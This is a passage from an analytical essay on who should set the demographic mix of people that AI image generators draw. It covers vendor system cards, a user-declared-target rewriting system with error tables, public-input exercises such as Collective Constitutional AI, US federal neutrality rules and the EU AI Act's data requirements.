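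The addendum also includes an eventual goal of making pictures better fit the user's location. That implies a different mix of people in each country, which conflicts with maximising entropy wherever the groups in the local population differ in size.

Google was similarly vague about its target for Imagen 3 in 2024. It measured 100 pictures for each of 140 professions and found that women's share of the faces with a clear gender had risen from 30% with Imagen 2 to 36%. Its stated aim was for pictures to reflect that anyone can be a doctor or a nurse. Drawing only men would violate that aim, but the aim isn't specific enough to determine whether 36% is too low.

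OpenAI's later system cards disclose less about the people its models draw. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) mainly cover prohibited content, biological risks and the marking of generated pictures, and neither gives demographic shares or a target. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index lists capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance as the subjects of the card for the newer Images 2.6.

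The Images 2.5 card mentions filters for data quality, personal information and harmful content, but not how they changed the mix of people. That omission matters because the filters for DALL·E 2 shifted its CEO pictures toward men. OpenAI may measure these effects internally, but outsiders have to sample the models to learn the current mix, and they have no stated target to compare it with.

### Letting users declare a target

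Nizam and Davis's prompt-rewriting system asks the user to state the target, which can be equal shares, a custom mix or statistics for a place such as the United States. For statistics, GPT-4o looks up the groups and their shares and returns them with sources and a confidence score. The system saves all of this, so anyone with the record can compare the pictures with the declared target.

In Nizam and Davis's example for "a doctor", GPT-4o returns 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. Even in this simple case, "other" covers nearly a fifth of the pictures but gives the prompt rewriter little to describe.

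If GPT-4o finds no statistics or reports low confidence, the system defaults to equal shares of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification that runs from light to dark. Users can replace this default with their own. But tuned language models tend to be overconfident, so GPT-4o may report high confidence in a wrong figure, and the system would then not use the default.

The main test used 36 prompts on one image model, a version of Stable Diffusion called Realistic Vision. Thirty prompts named occupations and six described people in other ways, such as "a friendly person". Nizam and Davis also tested three other models, but only with the occupations and the equal-shares target. They sorted skin tone into three bands (light, medium and dark) and added up the squared differences between each band's share and one-third.

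| Image model | Error before | Error with equal-shares target |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

The system spread the skin tones more evenly. For high-status jobs on Realistic Vision, the share of dark skin rose from under 2% to 30%. But the declared target for occupations was equal shares of *racial groups*, while the error measures distance from equal shares of *skin tones*. Nizam and Davis use racial labels as input because official statistics use them, and measure skin tone because they don't think anyone can reliably tell race from a picture.

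Both reasons are good, but together they mean that the table doesn't measure whether the system met its declared target. Suppose the user asks for a quarter each of White, Asian, Indian and Black people, and the generator draws the first two groups with light skin, the third with medium and the fourth with dark. The system has followed the request exactly, but its error is 0.042, worse than the 0.030 it actually scored on Realistic Vision. The comparison is sound for the six other prompts, because the fallback defined their target in skin types.

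Those six prompts also show how much the designers still decide. For one of them, "a person suspected of a crime", Nizam and Davis reject US arrest records as a target because the records partly reflect how the police operate. I agree with this decision, but it is a normative one that the designers made before any user was involved.

Users can also use this control for aims that the designers dislike. As a stress test, Nizam and Davis asked for 80% of the people shown in high-status jobs to be Black, and 86% of the 50 pictures showed the darkest skin type. The same setting would let a user exclude a group. Nizam and Davis acknowledge this risk and claim only that the system makes the target visible, not that the target is fair.

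### Asking the public

Companies have also asked members of the public how models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran *Collective Constitutional AI*, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed statements about AI behaviour and voted on each other's. The organisers turned the widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers during training. They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's, and the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test.

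In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a related exercise it calls collective alignment. About 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to prompts that involve values. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed some passages where the two differed.

Both exercises produced rules rather than distributions. A rule such as "be impartial" doesn't specify whether 31% or 50% of the CEOs an image generator draws should be women. Ranking answers one at a time can't set that share either, because a share is a property of many outputs together. The rules do affect the reference indirectly if a model trained on them later becomes the reference policy.

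Collective Constitutional AI also favours statements with support across different groups of voters. This is a sensible way to find principles that most people can accept, but it removes the questions that divide them, probably including what mix of people pictures should show.

Organisers could ask about shares directly. Suppose 60% of participants choose equal shares of women and men for "a CEO" and 40% choose the workforce figure of 31% women. The average is about 42% women, which no participant chose. The median is 50%, which gives the minority's choice no weight. The result therefore depends on how the organisers combine the votes, as well as whom they invite and how they word the question.

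### US rules on ideological neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be *truth-seeking*, which includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty, and *ideologically neutral*, which bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

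The order's opening criticises "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and gives the pictures of the pope and the Founding Fathers as an example. It attributes them to the model's training, though the available evidence about Gemini suggests that the handling of prompts is a more likely cause. However, the order defines the models it covers as ones that produce natural-language responses, so its requirements don't automatically apply to image generators.

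*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gives agencies the budget office's instructions for carrying out the order. Agencies should use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request for image tools. Contracts for language models must address both principles. Vendors have to provide an acceptable-use policy, a summary document such as a system card, help for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, details of training and the results of bias tests.

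These instructions require little disclosure of a reference. A vendor could satisfy the minimum with a system card like the one for Images 2.5, which contains no demographic target. The order also lets vendors meet the transparency part of the neutrality condition by publishing documents such as the system prompt, and it directs the budget office to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

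Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the principles in May. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted a contract clause. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports objections from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. The disputed parts include the "unbiased AI principles".

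The agency issued a revised version at the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, says it took effect on 19 October. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that month that the Pentagon had followed with guidance for its own buyers. These conditions apply only to government purchases, so a company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore them.

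#### Which reference does neutrality imply?

If the goal is truth, the reference should come from the historical or scientific record. That works for factual questions and for a prompt like "the Founding Fathers", but not for a prompt that leaves the answer open.

Neutrality is harder to define. One bias test the memo suggests uses paired prompts on political topics. Such a test typically gives a model the same request about each side and compares the answers. It assumes that the two sides deserve similar treatment. This is a normative target, and it is reasonable for many requests, but the test gives the wrong result when the evidence favours one side. The truth-seeking principle then has to take priority.

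Objecting to "manipulation" of representation also assumes that an unmanipulated mix exists. Suppose women are 10% of the CEOs that a raw generator draws, and a developer raises this to the workforce figure of 31%. The developer has manipulated the output relative to the raw model, but has made it more accurate relative to the workforce statistics. OpenAI's reweighting of the DALL·E 2 data raises the same problem, because it changed the mix to undo an earlier change. The order doesn't specify which baseline counts, so a vendor has to guess how an agency would judge either case.

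### The EU's demand for representative data

The European Union's AI Act regulates data more directly. For *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and setting of use. An image generator that illustrates articles would not normally be high-risk.

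The Act therefore presupposes an empirical reference and, unlike most proposals to match real-world shares, specifies which population to match. A hiring tool for Portugal needs data suited to applicants in Portugal, even if they differ from the world's population or the people represented on the web.

Proportional data may still include too few members of a small group to check the system properly. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, 5,000 representative records include only 100 of its members. An observed error rate of 10% for that group would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, compared with less than one point for everyone else. A developer may therefore need to collect extra records from the group, which makes the data less proportional. The word "sufficiently" seems to allow this.

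Representative records can also preserve unfair decisions. If a company rejected qualified women for years, a model trained on an accurate sample of its past decisions would learn to do the same. The Act separately requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, so an empirical reference alone isn't enough to comply. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

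The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary gives some information about the data, but not about how different examples were weighted, the reference policy or any target for the outputs.

### Who should decide?

Developers have to make some of these choices, because a KL penalty needs a probability for every output and neither a vote nor a law can supply those probabilities. Developers can also test for side effects, such as older people disappearing from a generator's outputs when it balances gender and race. The main objection to leaving the choice to developers is that they answer to their company, while the people affected can't contest a choice they can't see. OpenAI's use of entropy shows that a target can guide development even while the company denies having one. Publishing the target would let people criticize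 the choice, though the developer would still make the final decision.

There is a strong case for letting users choose the mix of people in pictures when the right mix depends on the purpose, because users know what the pictures are for. OpenAI's Joanne Jang, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, argues that AI lab employees shouldn't decide what people may create. Jang was discussing limits on content, but the argument also applies to the mix of people.

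However, most people probably won't declare a target. If 5% of users ask for equal shares of women and men and the rest accept a default of 10% women, only 12% of the people the generator draws will be women. The default therefore matters more than the options users are given, and a user can't set the default for everyone else. People who had no part in the request also see the pictures.

Those viewers are the best reason to involve the public. Someone who never uses an image generator may still see its pictures of doctors on a hospital's website. But the organizers of any exercise have to define which public to consult, and a sample of Americans has no obvious authority over defaults in India. A majority can also vote for a mix that leaves a small group out. In both exercises so far, participants only gave advice, because the company could decide which results to adopt.

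Governments can compel companies in a way that the other groups can't, and elected ones can claim a mandate. But a government could use this power to impose its own views, and the next one could reverse them. According to the Department of Energy's letter, the budget office replaced the previous administration's memos on buying AI in April 2025. Governments can also disagree with each other. The US memo lets agencies ask whether a vendor changed a model to comply with another government's regulation, so a vendor that rebalanced its data for the EU might have to explain this to an American buyer.

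I think a law that requires companies to disclose their references and targets is easier to justify than one that sets the shares. A disclosure law gives critics on all sides something to check, is more likely to survive a change of government, and would cost little. For the CEO generator, a company could write: "When a prompt leaves gender open, we aim for 50% women, within five percentage points. We last measured 49% in 1,000 pictures."
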